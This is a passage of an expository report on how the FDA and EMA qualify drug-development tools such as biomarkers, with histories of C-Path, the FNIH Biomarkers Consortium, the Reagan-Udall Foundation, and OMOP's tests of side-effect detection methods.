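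The first test case was the set of seven kidney markers from C-Path's safety consortium, which the FDA examined in a joint pilot with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the body that evaluates medicines for the European Union. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* dates the pilot to 2007, and the two agencies accepted the markers in 2008. The context of use was animal studies, because a protein that reveals kidney damage in rats may behave differently in people. Seventeen years after that decision, C-Path's *BmDR Newsletter* (2025) reported that a panel of six kidney markers had gone to the FDA for qualification in clinical trials.

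The FDA described its qualification procedure in draft guidance in 2010 and final guidance in 2014. A developer first received advice on the evidence it would need, then submitted that evidence for review. The agency ran the programme voluntarily and could have let it lapse.

### What Congress added in 2016

Section 3011 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, made the programme a legal duty for the FDA. The provision, now 21 U.S.C. § 357, requires a process with three submissions: a letter of intent, a qualification plan and a full qualification package. Once the agency qualifies a tool, "any person" may use it within its context of use to support a human trial or a marketing application.

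The duty is fairly weak, because Congress set no deadlines for the FDA's decisions and only told the agency to outline "reasonable timeframes" in guidance. The FDA's final guidance of November 2020 set targets of three months for a letter, six for a plan and ten for a full package. The programme also has no funding mechanism of its own, as Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hurry Up and Wait*. Companies' user fees, by contrast, help to pay for drug reviews.

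Congress also required the FDA to update a public record of every submission at least twice a year. The record includes the data the developer filed, the agency's written decision and whether outside experts took part. Section 357 exempts these disclosures from the criminal ban on revealing trade secrets but still protects confidential information in a drug's own application. For tools used to develop treatments against pandemics or biological attacks, Congress added an exception in 2019 for information that could affect national security.

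These rules give a company a reason to avoid the programme, because competitors can read the evidence it files for qualification but not the evidence it files with an unapproved drug.

Another disclosure rule partly solves the original problem without the qualification process. The FDA must publish a list of every surrogate endpoint it has based an approval on, such as viral load in HIV. Companies can therefore see which endpoints have worked in their rivals' applications, but the list does not include the underlying data.

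Section 357 also names research consortia as possible applicants, and the FDA may give priority to a tool that consortia have identified as important for public health. The agency may use grants or cooperative agreements to consult consortia as outside experts, and may consider their recommendations on a plan or package. A consortium could therefore apply for one tool and advise on another. Section 357 has no conflict-of-interest rule for this situation, but the FDA makes the final decision.

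The law does not lower the standard of evidence for approving a drug. A company that uses a qualified biomarker to choose patients still has to prove that its drug helps them.

### A brain scan and the three submissions

One of the imaging markers C-Path submitted helps researchers choose participants for Parkinson's trials. In Parkinson's disease, the brain loses cells that produce dopamine, but some people who join trials with early symptoms, such as a tremor, turn out not to have this loss. A SPECT scan uses a radioactive tracer to measure the dopamine transporter, a protein on the affected cells, so researchers can exclude people whose levels are normal.

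The EMA's context of use for the scan is "an enrichment biomarker for clinical trials targeting patients with early Parkinsonian symptoms". Enrichment means choosing patients in whom a drug's effect will be easier to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 percent of a trial's participants have normal scans and cannot benefit from the drug. The average effect then falls to 85 percent of what it is among the other participants. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so this trial would need about 38 percent more (1 ÷ 0.85² ≈ 1.38).

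To seek qualification in the United States, C-Path would begin with a letter of intent explaining why trials need the scan, how doctors would measure the transporter and what context of use C-Path proposed. The FDA can decline a letter for reasons that include its scientific merit. C-Path could then revise the proposal and try again, because a refusal at this point is not a final finding against the tool.

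If the FDA accepted the letter, C-Path would file a **qualification plan**, which sets out the existing evidence, the gaps and the studies that would fill them. C-Path might have to show that different hospitals read the same scan in the same way, and that people with normal scans do not decline as Parkinson's patients do. The FDA accepts or declines the plan before C-Path files its final evidence, so C-Path can correct a badly designed study while changing it still costs little.

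The **full qualification package** contains the completed studies and analyses. The FDA first decides whether to accept the package for review, and then whether the evidence supports the proposed context of use. According to the FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) qualification process*, the agency assembles a review team from several disciplines for each tool. When it qualifies a tool, it publishes the decision with an executive summary and redacted reviews.

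C-Path could later submit more data to widen the context of use, for example to people at high risk of Parkinson's but without symptoms. Under the guidance, another organisation can also seek an additional qualification by filing its own letter of intent.

The FDA can modify or withdraw a qualification if it decides the tool is not appropriate for its context of use, for instance because new evidence casts doubt on the original studies. It must publish the change, and the original applicant can demand a meeting before the change takes effect. Section 357 does not give this right to a company halfway through a trial using the tool, even though that company may have more to lose.

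### The same scan in Europe

The EMA qualified the scan, but the FDA issued only a letter of support, which encourages researchers to keep studying a promising marker. *Transforming Drug Development for Neurological Disorders* (Stephenson, Belfiore-Oshan and colleagues, 2023) lists the regulatory milestones of C-Path's neurology programmes. The FDA issued its letter in 2015, and the EMA issued its own letter of support in 2016 and a qualification opinion in 2018.

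The European procedure is also voluntary, but it separates advice from the final opinion more sharply. A developer can ask for qualification advice while still planning studies, as C-Path did for its scan in 2015 and 2016. When the evidence is ready, the EMA's experts draft a qualification opinion and publish it for scientists to comment on before a committee adopts it. Section 357 does not require such a public consultation. Unlike the FDA, the EMA charges fees for its procedure.

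Another C-Path marker had a similar history. In 2011 the EMA qualified low volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, as a sign that a person with mild cognitive problems was likely to develop dementia. The FDA issued a letter of support for the marker four years later. The FDA went further with C-Path's computer model of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. In 2013, the year the EMA qualified the model, the FDA declared it "fit for purpose", a form of acceptance separate from qualification.

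These examples help explain how C-Path can report 41 tools endorsed by regulators when the FDA had qualified only 20 from all applicants by the start of 2026. C-Path's total must include European opinions or weaker forms of endorsement.

Qualifying a context of use also doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development*, written by EMA staff, reports a search of a public registry for trials that used the markers the agency had qualified. One opinion covered a combination of low amyloid and high tau, two proteins in spinal fluid linked to Alzheimer's. Of the 28 relevant trials, only six used the combination. The EMA had not defined "low" or "high", so researchers chose their own limits. Another opinion allowed trials to use kidney volume, together with the patient's age and kidney function, to predict the course of an inherited kidney disease. None of the eight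 trials that used kidney volume included the other two measures.

### How many tools the FDA has qualified, and how quickly

The FDA (2026) counted 151 projects in development and 20 qualified tools on 1 January 2026, across four programmes:

| Programme | Letter of intent accepted | Plan accepted | Qualified to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers | 53 | 10 | 11 |
| Clinical outcome assessments | 57 | 10 | 8 |
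| Animal models | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| ISTAND (novel tools) | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 129 | 22 | 20 |

About 85 percent of the projects in development had not moved past an accepted letter. Some developers are probably still collecting evidence, and others may have quietly given up, since the FDA sets no deadline for the next submission.

Collins and colleagues, who work for the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, examined the biomarker programme as it stood on 1 July 2025. Developers had proposed 99 projects, of which the FDA had accepted 61 and qualified eight. It had reviewed all eight under the older voluntary process and qualified the most recent in 2018.

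The FDA's 2020 guidance set targets of three months for reviewing letters of intent and six months for reviewing qualification plans. Letters took a median of six months overall, but the median rose from 5.1 months for those filed before the guidance to 13.4 months for the 12 filed after it. Qualification plans took a median of 14 months overall and 11.9 months for those filed after the guidance.

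Developers took even longer than the FDA, needing a median of 32 months to submit a plan after the agency accepted their letter, or 47 months if the biomarker was a surrogate endpoint. Adding the medians gives a rough total of 52 months before a developer can file its full package, including 20 months of FDA review. Collins and colleagues could calculate the 32-month median only for projects that had reached a plan, so the true total for a typical project is probably higher.

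Clinical outcome assessments moved somewhat faster through each review. Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025), in *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*, found average review times of 3.6 months for letters, 8.4 for plans and 12.5 for full packages. The FDA met its targets for 51 percent of letters and 60 percent of both plans and packages, although the researchers had dates for only five packages. These times look better partly because they exclude the FDA's initial check that a submission is complete, which averaged 27 days for letters and 76 for plans.

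The whole process took six years on average for an outcome assessment, and about seven for C-Path's four successful questionnaires. The one for adults with advanced non-small cell lung cancer took 6.7 years, and a diary of night-time asthma symptoms took 8.4.

Public-private partnerships submitted 43 percent of the 86 outcome assessments that Yang and colleagues counted in October 2024, slightly more than universities. C-Path alone submitted 22 percent. Drug companies and other private firms submitted only 15 percent, although they stood to benefit from the tools. In Europe, consortia and foundations started slightly more than half of the EMA's biomarker procedures between 2008 and 2020. They also started 15 of the 18 follow-up procedures, which suggests consortia are more willing than companies to keep working on a marker after the first round.

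The EMA issued nine biomarker opinions in those thirteen years, or about 0.7 a year. The FDA qualified 11 biomarkers from 2008 to 2025, or about 0.6 a year. The comparison is rough, because a single decision can cover several markers and the EMA's nine exclude the joint kidney pilot. But the rates are close enough to suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the science or in finding someone to fund it. Faster FDA reviews would help, but they probably would not produce dozens of new biomarkers a year.

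The FDA's record improved soon after Collins and colleagues collected their data. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* reports that the agency qualified three biomarkers in the last two months of 2025:

- Glutamate dehydrogenase, an enzyme in the blood, indicates liver injury caused by drugs. C-Path's safety consortium had helped to develop the evidence for it, and the EMA had issued a letter of support in 2018.
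- AIM-NASH is an artificial intelligence system that assesses liver tissue from patients with a form of fatty liver disease.
- Bone mineral density can stand in for fractures in trials of osteoporosis drugs. It was the first surrogate endpoint to come through the qualification programme, nearly a year later than expected.

They were apparently the first biomarkers to complete the process that Congress had created nine years earlier.

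### Why companies still use their own applications

The main criticism of the programme is that a company rarely needs it, because it can use a new test to support its own drug application without having the test qualified. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) argues that getting a test accepted within one application can be faster, follows the drug's own schedule and protects proprietary data. With qualification, the company or consortium pays for the evidence and everyone else can use it. The FDA might also approve a context of use that does not suit the company's trial.

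The paper came from a working group that included staff of Amgen, Genentech and AstraZeneca as well as Klaus Romero, C-Path's chief executive. Companies that would benefit from an easier process had a large part in writing it, but so did Romero, who had little reason to exaggerate the programme's failures because C-Path's success depends partly on qualification.

The group also reported that companies were unsure whether the FDA's review divisions would accept a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence. If a division can ask for more, qualification has not solved the problem it was meant to solve.

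The record of outcome assessments gives some support to this worry. The FDA qualified all seven in Yang and colleagues' study only for "exploratory use", meaning that a company could measure the result in a trial but could not count on it to win approval. Three of the seven had supported the FDA's assessment of an approved drug, always as a secondary or exploratory measure. The other four were C-Path's questionnaires, which had not yet contributed to an approval after an average of seven years' work.

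The most successful of the seven was the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, which asks people with heart failure about their symptoms and daily lives. Companies had used it in drug applications since 2003, and the FDA qualified it in 2020. It appeared on the labels of several drugs, but at least one company had used it as a secondary measure before qualification. Qualification therefore did little to change how companies could use it.

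In 2014 the FDA qualified another questionnaire, EXACT, which records flare-ups of chronic lung disease. When a company later asked to use it as a secondary measure for a drug that won approval in 2019, the agency said an exploratory role was more appropriate. Trials of three lung drugs used EXACT, but all three drugs' labels cited an older questionnaire that the FDA had never qualified.

Yang and colleagues worked mainly at Genentech, a drug company that would like a faster and more predictable programme. Their count of approvals also leaves out companies that used a questionnaire in early trials to decide whether to continue. Even so, a company reading these examples could reasonably decide to take its evidence straight to the division reviewing its drug.

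The FDA maintains that qualification was never meant to replace this route. In its answers to developers' questions, it says that a tool does not need to be qualified and that its reviewers will assess an unqualified tool as part of the drug's application. It recommends qualification for tools that could serve several drug programmes, because qualification can reduce duplicated work and make later acceptance easier. It also encourages developers to form partnerships and share the cost.

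This defence is strongest for safety tests, which must work on rivals' compounds as well as a company's own. Five of the 11 qualified biomarkers concern safety, according to AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers*, and only one is a surrogate endpoint. So the programme has been most useful for the kind of shared problem that first brought rival companies together at C-Path.

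Some reformers want to make the single-application route more useful to other companies. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026) looks for ways to reuse biomarker evidence from individual drug programmes, particularly for surrogate endpoints and rare diseases. Reusing evidence would be quicker than repeating the research for qualification, but the companies that own the data would need a reason to share it.

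The Friends of Cancer Research group proposed that the FDA qualify a tool for limited, lower-risk uses first and allow more important uses as evidence accumulates. A consortium could then offer its members something useful before finishing all its studies. The group thinks such a formal system would require a new law. It also wants clearer accountability for late reviews and assurance that review divisions will respect the FDA's own qualification decisions.

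The agency has made smaller changes. In February 2026 it issued a revised outline for biomarker letters of intent and updated how developers request meetings before filing a letter or after a decision. It has also announced a biomarker incubator, according to AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*. In April, Moser's *US FDA Biomarker Qualification Process Improving, But Workload Remains An Issue* (2026) reported progress but a continuing workload problem. The next renewal of drug user fees, due in 2027, could give the programme more money.

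### ISTAND and alternatives to animal tests

The FDA's older programmes covered biomarkers, outcome assessments and certain animal models, but did not clearly cover tools such as a chip lined with human liver cells or software that assesses patients. In November 2020 the agency opened a pilot for such tools, Innovative Science and Technology Approaches for New Drugs (ISTAND). Tools eligible for qualification follow the same three steps and disclosure rules as those in the older programmes. For other ideas, the FDA continues discussions with the developer, which can lead to a public meeting, a white paper or guidance, according to its *Innovative Science and Technology Approaches for New Drugs (ISTAND) Program*.

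The agency made ISTAND permanent in 2025. In *FDA Advances Drug Development Innovation by Establishing ISTAND as Permanent Qualification Program*, FDA officials Buckman-Garner and Thanh Hai said that the pilot had accepted eight submissions, including three based on artificial intelligence and two for assessing safety without animals. They called this a high number and gave it as the reason for making the programme permanent. But acceptance meant only that the FDA had agreed to work on the tools. By January 2026, more than five years after ISTAND began, it had 16 projects and no qualified tools.

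Companies that advise drug developers sometimes blur this distinction. *FDA accepts first in silico drug development tool under ISTAND program* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Freyr, reports that in June 2026 the FDA accepted a computer model that predicts liver injury caused by drugs. It says that acceptance marks the model as suitable for use in drug applications. But under section 357, acceptance only lets the tool's developer continue through the qualification process, and a drug company would still have to justify the model to the reviewers of its own application.

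Demand for such tools has grown because the FDA wants companies to rely less on animals. It announced this policy in April 2025 and issued draft guidance on 18 March 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA Policy Tracker 2026* (2026). The guidance encourages "new approach methodologies", which include lab-grown human cells, chemical tests and computer models. A company has to show that its method is relevant to human biology and suits its intended use.

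A company that is unsure whether a method is suitable should consult the division that would review its drug. This is practical for a company planning a trial, but the method is then still considered within a single drug application. If one division accepts a liver chip for a cancer drug, the maker of a diabetes drug may still not know whether its own reviewers would accept it.

C-Path formed a coalition to work on this problem. Its announcement, *Critical Path Institute Launches New Approach Methodologies Developer Coalition* (19 May 2026), lists eight founding members, including a patient organisation, the Myhre Syndrome Foundation, and three companies that make laboratory models of human organs, CN Bio, Emulate and InSphero. The coalition plans to write a framework for qualifying complex models built from human cells. The framework would let drug companies compare the evidence for a particular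 use, such as detecting liver toxicity or testing heart function. Graham Marsh, who leads the programme, said that developers had often had to work through qualification on their own.

Many of the coalition's members sell tests, so their interests differ from those of the drug companies that shared kidney tests in 2006, which competed to sell drugs. If the FDA qualified one company's liver chip, any drug developer could rely on it but might have to buy it from that company. The members can still cooperate on the standard of evidence that any chip should meet, but even a technical standard could favour one design.

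C-Path also wants the coalition to be a "unified voice" for developers in discussions with regulators. That is closer to the work of a trade association than to C-Path's usual role as a neutral third party, and it could make the proposed standards look as if they were written to suit the developers. C-Path also plans to involve drug companies, regulators and patients. Drug companies in particular have good reason to reject a weak standard, because an unreliable chip could lead them to test an unsafe compound in people.

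## Two foundations as alternative conveners

Two foundations linked to federal agencies have also brought drug companies and the FDA together. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH) has run the Biomarkers Consortium since 2006. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, which Congress created in FDAAA, supports the FDA's scientific work. FNIH had been raising private money for ten years before it took on biomarkers, while the Reagan-Udall Foundation began amid a dispute in Congress over whether it should receive any public money.

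### How the Biomarkers Consortium works

Congress ordered the creation of FNIH in 1990 to support the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The foundation's first task was to raise private money for posts that would attract well-known scientists, as Gallo, Hogue and Sargent explain in *Agency-Related Nonprofit Research Foundations and Corporations* (2022). In 1993 Congress added collaboration with universities and industry to its duties, so NIH had a host when it wanted companies to work together on biomarkers.

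By February 2006, NIH officials had decided that FNIH would manage the consortium, but they still had to write its rules on patents and data, according to NIH's *IC Directors' Meeting Highlights* (2006). The consortium opened that October. FNIH, NIH, the FDA, several nonprofits and two trade associations created it, according to Barker's *The Biomarkers Consortium*. One of the trade associations was the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), which represents large drug companies. The FDA took part under its Critical Path Initiative, according to NIH's *Partnership Examples*. Seven drug companies were among the first funders, and five of them had already joined C-Path's safety consortium in spring 2006.

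Four steering committees, one each for cancer, metabolic disorders, neuroscience, and inflammation and immunity, choose the scientific problems. A steering committee first approves the concept for a project. A project team then writes a detailed plan, which the executive committee must authorise before work on it can begin. A slide presentation by Wholley lists three senior FDA officials on the executive committee, including Janet Woodcock, alongside people from Eli Lilly, Merck, Johnson & Johnson and a biotechnology trade association.

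The FDA therefore helps to govern this consortium, whereas it only advised C-Path's. In 2019 it held almost a third of the seats on the executive committee (Borfitz, 2019, *Critical Biomarkers Emerging From ‘Not-So-Sexy’ Science*). Chris Leptak, who helped to run the FDA's biomarker qualification programme, was a member of the committee. This meant that FDA officials were approving projects that might later come before their own agency for a decision.

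The cancer committee's work on circulating tumour cells, which are cancer cells that have entered the bloodstream, shows how a project can start. Several companies were developing rival ways to count and analyse these cells. *Considerations in the development of circulating tumor cell technology for clinical use* (Parkinson, Dracopoli and colleagues, 2012) describes how the committee held a workshop, then convened a working group to design studies that would compare the technologies. The paper's writers included an FDA scientist, staff of several drug companies, Carolyn Compton of C-Path and an employee of Veridex, which already sold an FDA-cleared test. Veridex knew the subject well but had a commercial interest in how the studies would compare its test with the others.

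Members' dues pay for the consortium's core operations, and each project raises its own money. The first two projects tested whether a type of PET scan could show how well treatment was working in lymphoma and lung cancer. Barker reports that the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, promised $1.5 million for the lung study and about $2.25 million in staff time and other support for the lymphoma study. FNIH was to raise another $7.5 million over five years and had collected half of it by the launch. This arrangement lets a company pay for a study that interests it without financing the others, but a problem that interests no company may go unstudied.

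### Who owns the data and inventions

The Biomarkers Consortium's *General Intellectual Property and Data Sharing Principles* (2020) requires team members to disclose, before a project begins, any patents or patent applications that others would probably need to carry out the work or use its results. This makes it harder for a company to help establish a test and then reveal that everyone must pay to use it.

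Companies keep ownership of the data and patents they bring to a project, but give the rest of the team a free licence to use them for research on that project only. If a project combines old data from several companies, the team pools the data as far as antitrust rules require and removes the companies' names. FNIH's lawyers check the team's agreement for antitrust problems before anyone signs the final version.

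New inventions belong to the inventor's employer, and neither FNIH nor the consortium can own them. The employer must give the other team members a free licence and offer outsiders a licence for research. Like C-Path's patent rules, these terms favour members over outsiders, who may have to negotiate and pay to sell a test based on the invention.

The rules are looser for federal agencies, which share their existing data and know-how but promise only to give "serious consideration" to requests to license their inventions. Participants can still challenge one another's patents in court. If a company plans to abandon a patent on a consortium invention, the executive committee can find another organisation to take it over.

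### The adiponectin project from proposal to result

The consortium's first completed project concerned type 2 diabetes. Doctors usually judge a diabetes drug by its effect on HbA1c, a blood measurement that reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months and can take three months to change. Adiponectin, a hormone made by fat cells, rises when patients take drugs called PPAR agonists. If an early rise predicted a later fall in HbA1c, a company could find out much sooner whether the drug was working.

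GlaxoSmithKline, Eli Lilly, Merck and Roche had all tested PPAR agonists, but each had only its own data. The slides *FNIH Biomarkers Consortium Adiponectin Project*, by project leader John Wagner of Merck, describe how the companies came to work together. A proposal went to the consortium in 2007. After the metabolic committee approved the concept, the four companies searched their completed trials for relevant data, and their lawyers negotiated terms for sharing it. The executive committee reviewed the plan before the project began.

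The companies sent blinded data from phase 2 trials to a single database at Quintiles, a firm that runs trials under contract. According to FNIH's *Biomarkers Consortium Completes First Project* (2010), a Quintiles statistician and an NIH statistician analysed the data in parallel so that each could catch the other's mistakes. Scientists from the companies, NIH and the FDA supervised the analysis.

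The team published its analysis of 2,688 patients in *Utility of Adiponectin as a Biomarker Predictive of Glycemic Efficacy Is Demonstrated* (Wagner, Wright and colleagues, 2009). Adiponectin rose in those who took PPAR agonists but not in those who took other diabetes drugs. Patients whose adiponectin had risen more after six to eight weeks tended to have larger falls in HbA1c later.

The early change in adiponectin correlated weakly with the later change in HbA1c. The correlation was −0.21, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes with variation in the other, which is about 4 percent. Wagner's slides also give a correlation of 0.49, or about 24 percent of the variation, for fasting glucose, an ordinary blood-sugar test taken at the same early visits.

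The team also tested how well each measurement identified patients whose HbA1c would fall by at least 0.7 percentage points. Given one patient who responded this well and one who did not, a model using the starting adiponectin level and its early change would score the responder higher 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same model with glucose would do so 82 percent of the time.

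| Early measurement | Correlation with later HbA1c change | Chance of ranking a responder higher |
|---|---|---|
| Adiponectin | −0.21 | 79% |
| Fasting glucose | 0.49 | 82% |

A standard test thus predicted the outcome at least as well as the new biomarker. In its announcement, FNIH called adiponectin "robust" and compared its speed with that of HbA1c, but did not mention how well glucose had performed. In a follow-up article, Wagner, Prince and colleagues (2010) claimed only "potential utility" for adiponectin and said the most important lesson was that companies could cooperate in this way.

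That is a fair reading of the project, which took about two years with existing data. Wagner's slides list several problems. The companies had measured adiponectin with different tests, and none had data from before the sixth week. Blinding and pooling the data protected the companies but made it hard to study the effect of different doses. The data-sharing terms were difficult to negotiate, though later teams could use them as a template.

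Companies agreed to share more in later projects. Borfitz reports that six companies gave the Vol-PACT project raw data from 12 phase 3 cancer trials, including scans from trials of pembrolizumab, one of Merck's most important drugs. Doctors usually judge whether a tumour is growing by measuring its longest diameter, but two people measuring the same scan can disagree. The researchers wanted a better measurement that software could calculate. Joseph Menetski, who led the consortium, thought such a measurement might halve the size of some trials, although the analysis was still under way.

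### The Reagan-Udall Foundation and DeLauro's objections

Congress gave the Reagan-Udall Foundation the task of helping the FDA modernise product development, speed up innovation and improve safety, for food and cosmetics as well as medicines. The foundation was to identify unmet scientific needs and support research on them, with money from donations, patents and the FDA's budget.

The law reserved four of the 14 board seats for industry, according to The Gray Sheet's *Reagan-Udall pushback* (2007). The heads of the FDA, NIH and two other health agencies chose the first members from lists that included candidates from trade associations and patient groups. Congress let the board write the policies on conflicts of interest and on which donations to accept.

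Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the FDA's budget. On 1 November 2007, five weeks after FDAAA became law, she wrote to the FDA commissioner and asked him to stop setting up the foundation until rules against industry influence were in place. She wrote that research endorsed by the foundation had "enormous" potential to put pressure on FDA staff.

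Merck had withdrawn Vioxx only three years earlier, and she feared that the foundation, and Critical Path work more generally, could lead the FDA to approve products on "lower standards for safety and efficacy", according to Pink Sheet's *Congressional obstacle for Reagan-Udall Foundation*. For example, companies might donate to the foundation, which might then support research in favour of a quicker test. FDA reviewers could still reject the test, but they would have to reject work backed by a foundation with their own commissioner on its board.

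The FDA went ahead and announced the board on 16 November. Its chairman was Mark McClellan, a former FDA commissioner, and its members included people from Genzyme and Johnson & Johnson, Pink Sheet reported. Congress then passed a spending bill that gave the FDA nearly $1.73 billion but barred it from transferring any of that money to the foundation, according to FDAnews' *Appropriations Bill Bans Funds for Reagan-Udall Foundation*.

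The sum at stake was $500,000, in an $18 billion bill for agriculture and related agencies. McCaughan argued in *Undermining the Foundation* that the dispute was really about whether industry should have any say in how regulation developed. He described the foundation as the one part of the 2007 drug safety law that excited both the FDA and the industry. DeLauro could reasonably see that shared enthusiasm as grounds for suspicion.

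In April 2012 the FDA still had not transferred any money to the Reagan-Udall Foundation. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg told Congress that the agency had not decided how much to give, according to The Tan Sheet's *DeLauro Presses Hamburg On FDA’s Reagan-Udall Funding* (2012). DeLauro now also asked why the foundation should receive guaranteed money when other nonprofits had to compete for it. C-Path, for instance, received its FDA money through grants.

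The foundation's bylaws, as amended in 2021, meet part of DeLauro's original objection. They allow up to 17 appointed members, of whom no more than five may come from industry. At least three must come from academic research, two from patient or consumer groups and one from health care providers. But the industry cap is no stricter than the original law's limit of four in 14, since both are about 29 percent. The foundation has its own staff and research agenda, according to The Washington Times' *Reagan-Udall Foundation*, which protects it from the FDA's influence, but DeLauro was worried about the influence of companies.

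Gallo and her colleagues at the Congressional Research Service point out that such foundations are generally exempt from the laws that give the public access to agencies' records and meetings. The Reagan-Udall board also fills its own vacancies, so senators do not question its members before they take office. This left the budget as one of the few ways Congress could influence the foundation, but withholding public money made the foundation more dependent on private donors.

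The FDA eventually began to fund the foundation, transferring between $1 million and $1.25 million a year from 2016. In March 2022 Congress raised the permitted range to between $1.25 million and $5 million. By then the foundation had raised or received nearly $21 million since 2009, including the FDA's transfers. C-Path received almost the same amount from the FDA alone in the year to June 2025.

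With this smaller budget, the foundation has mostly helped others to share and analyse data. In March 2020, for example, it started the COVID-19 Evidence Accelerator with Friends of Cancer Research. Health systems, universities and technology companies analysed patient records in parallel to answer questions about diagnosing and treating the disease, and met weekly to compare results. The foundation has also given companies and researchers access to health records for studies of drug safety.

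### C-Path and the foundations compared

According to *Consortia-pedia* (2013), FasterCures' survey of more than 250 medical research consortia, governments often put such work in an outside organisation because it can raise private money and help them avoid conflicts of interest. Government agencies had initiated 42 percent of the consortia surveyed. FasterCures included C-Path's safety consortium among these, which supports Woosley's view that the FDA was the driving force behind it.

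| | C-Path | Biomarkers Consortium | Reagan-Udall Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | Scientists and business people in Arizona, with FDA support | FNIH, NIH, the FDA, trade associations and nonprofits | Congress |
| Who pays | The FDA, companies, foundations and other donors | Members' dues for core operations; companies, charities and NIH for projects | Donors, grants and a yearly FDA transfer |
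| The FDA's role | Advises the consortia and is the largest funder | Helps to govern through the executive committee | The commissioner sits on the board |
| Who owns the results | Companies can patent methods but must give other members access | The inventor's employer, which must license the rest of the team free of charge | The foundation can receive income from patents |
| What happens to them | C-Path submits tools to regulators and offers them to developers | Teams publish their findings and seek qualification for some biomarkers | The FDA and outside researchers use the data and analyses |

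The statute that created the Reagan-Udall Foundation gave it an official purpose and a claim on the FDA's budget, but the foundation was slow to become a working organisation. FNIH had also started slowly, though it faced no comparable fight over industry influence. Congress ordered its creation in 1990, but it was not incorporated until 1996. C-Path needed only two years, because its founders did not have to wait for Congress.

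A research agency's foundation had other advantages. NIH could contribute scientists and money, and it does not approve drugs, so companies could work with it without exposing their results to a regulator. FNIH also had many more donors. By 2022 it had raised more than $1.2 billion for all its work, though only a small part was for the Biomarkers Consortium. An undated FNIH slide lists the consortium's total so far as $14 million, compared with $27 million for a single project on brain imaging in Alzheimer's disease.

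The consortium is still active. Companies including AbbVie, Biogen and Takeda paid for an Alzheimer's study that FNIH announced in February 2026. NIH Record's *Celebrating Two Decades of Biomarker Innovation* credits the consortium with 35 validated methods, materials or measures and support for ten FDA guidance documents. The 35 cannot be compared directly with the 41 C-Path tools that regulators have endorsed, because a method can be scientifically valid without a regulator accepting it.

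Three organisations are too few to show which kind of founder works best, especially as they had different jobs. C-Path began with a specific problem that companies already wanted to solve, while Congress gave the Reagan-Udall Foundation a general mission and left it to find projects. The two more productive conveners, C-Path and FNIH, also worked together. In 2016 FNIH led the drafting of a framework for the evidence a biomarker needs, with contributions from the FDA, C-Path and drug companies, according to FNIH's *The Biomarkers Consortium* (2016). Two years later the FDA qualified the first safety biomarker for use in human trials, a urine test for kidney injury that the Biomarkers Consortium and C-Path had developed jointly.

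## Shared surveillance of adverse events through OMOP and Sentinel

FNIH also managed the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), in which drug companies, academic scientists and the FDA tested how reliably researchers could detect side effects in medical records. The FDA had reason to take part because Congress had ordered it in 2007 to build a surveillance system that used such records. The agency started work on that system, Sentinel, before anyone knew how well the available methods worked.

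### What doctors' reports miss

The FDA's older system of spontaneous reports is poor at revealing common harms such as heart attacks. At the rates in Merck's APPROVe trial, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would see about 0.75 heart attacks, strokes and other clot-related events a year among them, compared with 0.39 without the drug. That is roughly one extra event every three years, which the doctor would probably blame on age or smoking. Among a million patients treated for a year, the same difference comes to about 7,200 extra events.

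Counting the reports would not have revealed this. Doctors report only some of the harm they see, and many reports lack the details needed to judge the cause, according to *Developing a Standardized and Reusable Method to Link Distributed Health Plan Databases*.

Insurance claims show how many people took a drug, which spontaneous reports do not. A pharmacy bills the insurer when it fills a prescription, and a hospital bills it for treating a heart attack. The insurer also records when each patient joined and left the plan. Researchers can therefore work out how many people took a drug, how long they took it and how many of them had heart attacks, even if nobody suspected the drug of causing them.

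Insurance claims have few clinical details, as *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* explains. A bill for a blood test, for example, usually doesn't include the result. Electronic health records can add test results, blood pressure and doctors' notes, but they usually cover fewer people.

Neither kind of record shows what would have happened to the same patients without the drug. If doctors preferred Vioxx for older patients with stomach trouble, those patients might have had more heart attacks whatever they took. Statisticians had several ways to correct for such differences, but they did not know which worked best.

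### OMOP's experiments

OMOP was founded in 2008, according to *Analysis of treatment pathways for three chronic diseases using OMOP CDM*, and did most of its work between 2009 and 2013. Drug companies, including Merck and Pfizer, paid for much of it, and the FDA helped to govern it. The companies had reason to care about the methods because a poor one could wrongly implicate a safe drug. The FDA shared that concern and also worried that a poor method could miss a dangerous drug.

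The researchers first had to make the databases comparable, since one might record heart attacks in American billing codes and another in a hospital's own terms. OMOP developed a common data model, a fixed set of tables and standard vocabularies. Once the holders of the databases had converted their records to this model, they could all run the same analysis program.

OMOP then tested the methods on two kinds of drug-outcome pairs. In positive controls, the drug was known to cause the outcome, and in negative controls, nobody believed it did. A good method should flag the positive controls but not the negative ones.

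Ryan, Madigan and colleagues reported the first experiment in 2012. They ran eight methods on ten databases covering more than 130 million people, using 9 positive and 44 negative controls. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, every method raised false alarms for more than 18 percent of the negative controls, and fewer than 38 percent of each method's alarms were correct.

The best method ranked a harmful pair above a harmless one 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers set thresholds strict enough to limit false alarms to 10 percent of the harmless pairs, the methods detected only 9 to 33 percent of the harmful ones.

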